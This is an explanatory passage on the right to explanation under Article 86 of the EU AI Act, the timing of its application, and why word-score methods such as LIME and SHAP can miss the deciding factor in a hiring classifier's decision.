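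Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part, according to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of certain high-risk systems, including ones used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024).

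Article 86 appears to apply from 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. A July 2026 amendment delayed the main rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The delay covers three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

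Word scores alone are unlikely to satisfy either law because they don't describe the system's role, such as whether a recruiter read the application or only saw its ranking. They can help identify the main elements of a decision if someone has tested them on the classifier and put them into plain language.

They can also miss the deciding factor. Suppose a classifier rejects a job application because it doesn't mention a forklift licence. LIME and the usual SHAP software score only the words in the application, so the licence can't appear in the explanation. Adding "forklift licence" to the text and running the classifier again would show its effect, and would give the applicant the kind of answer the Court described.
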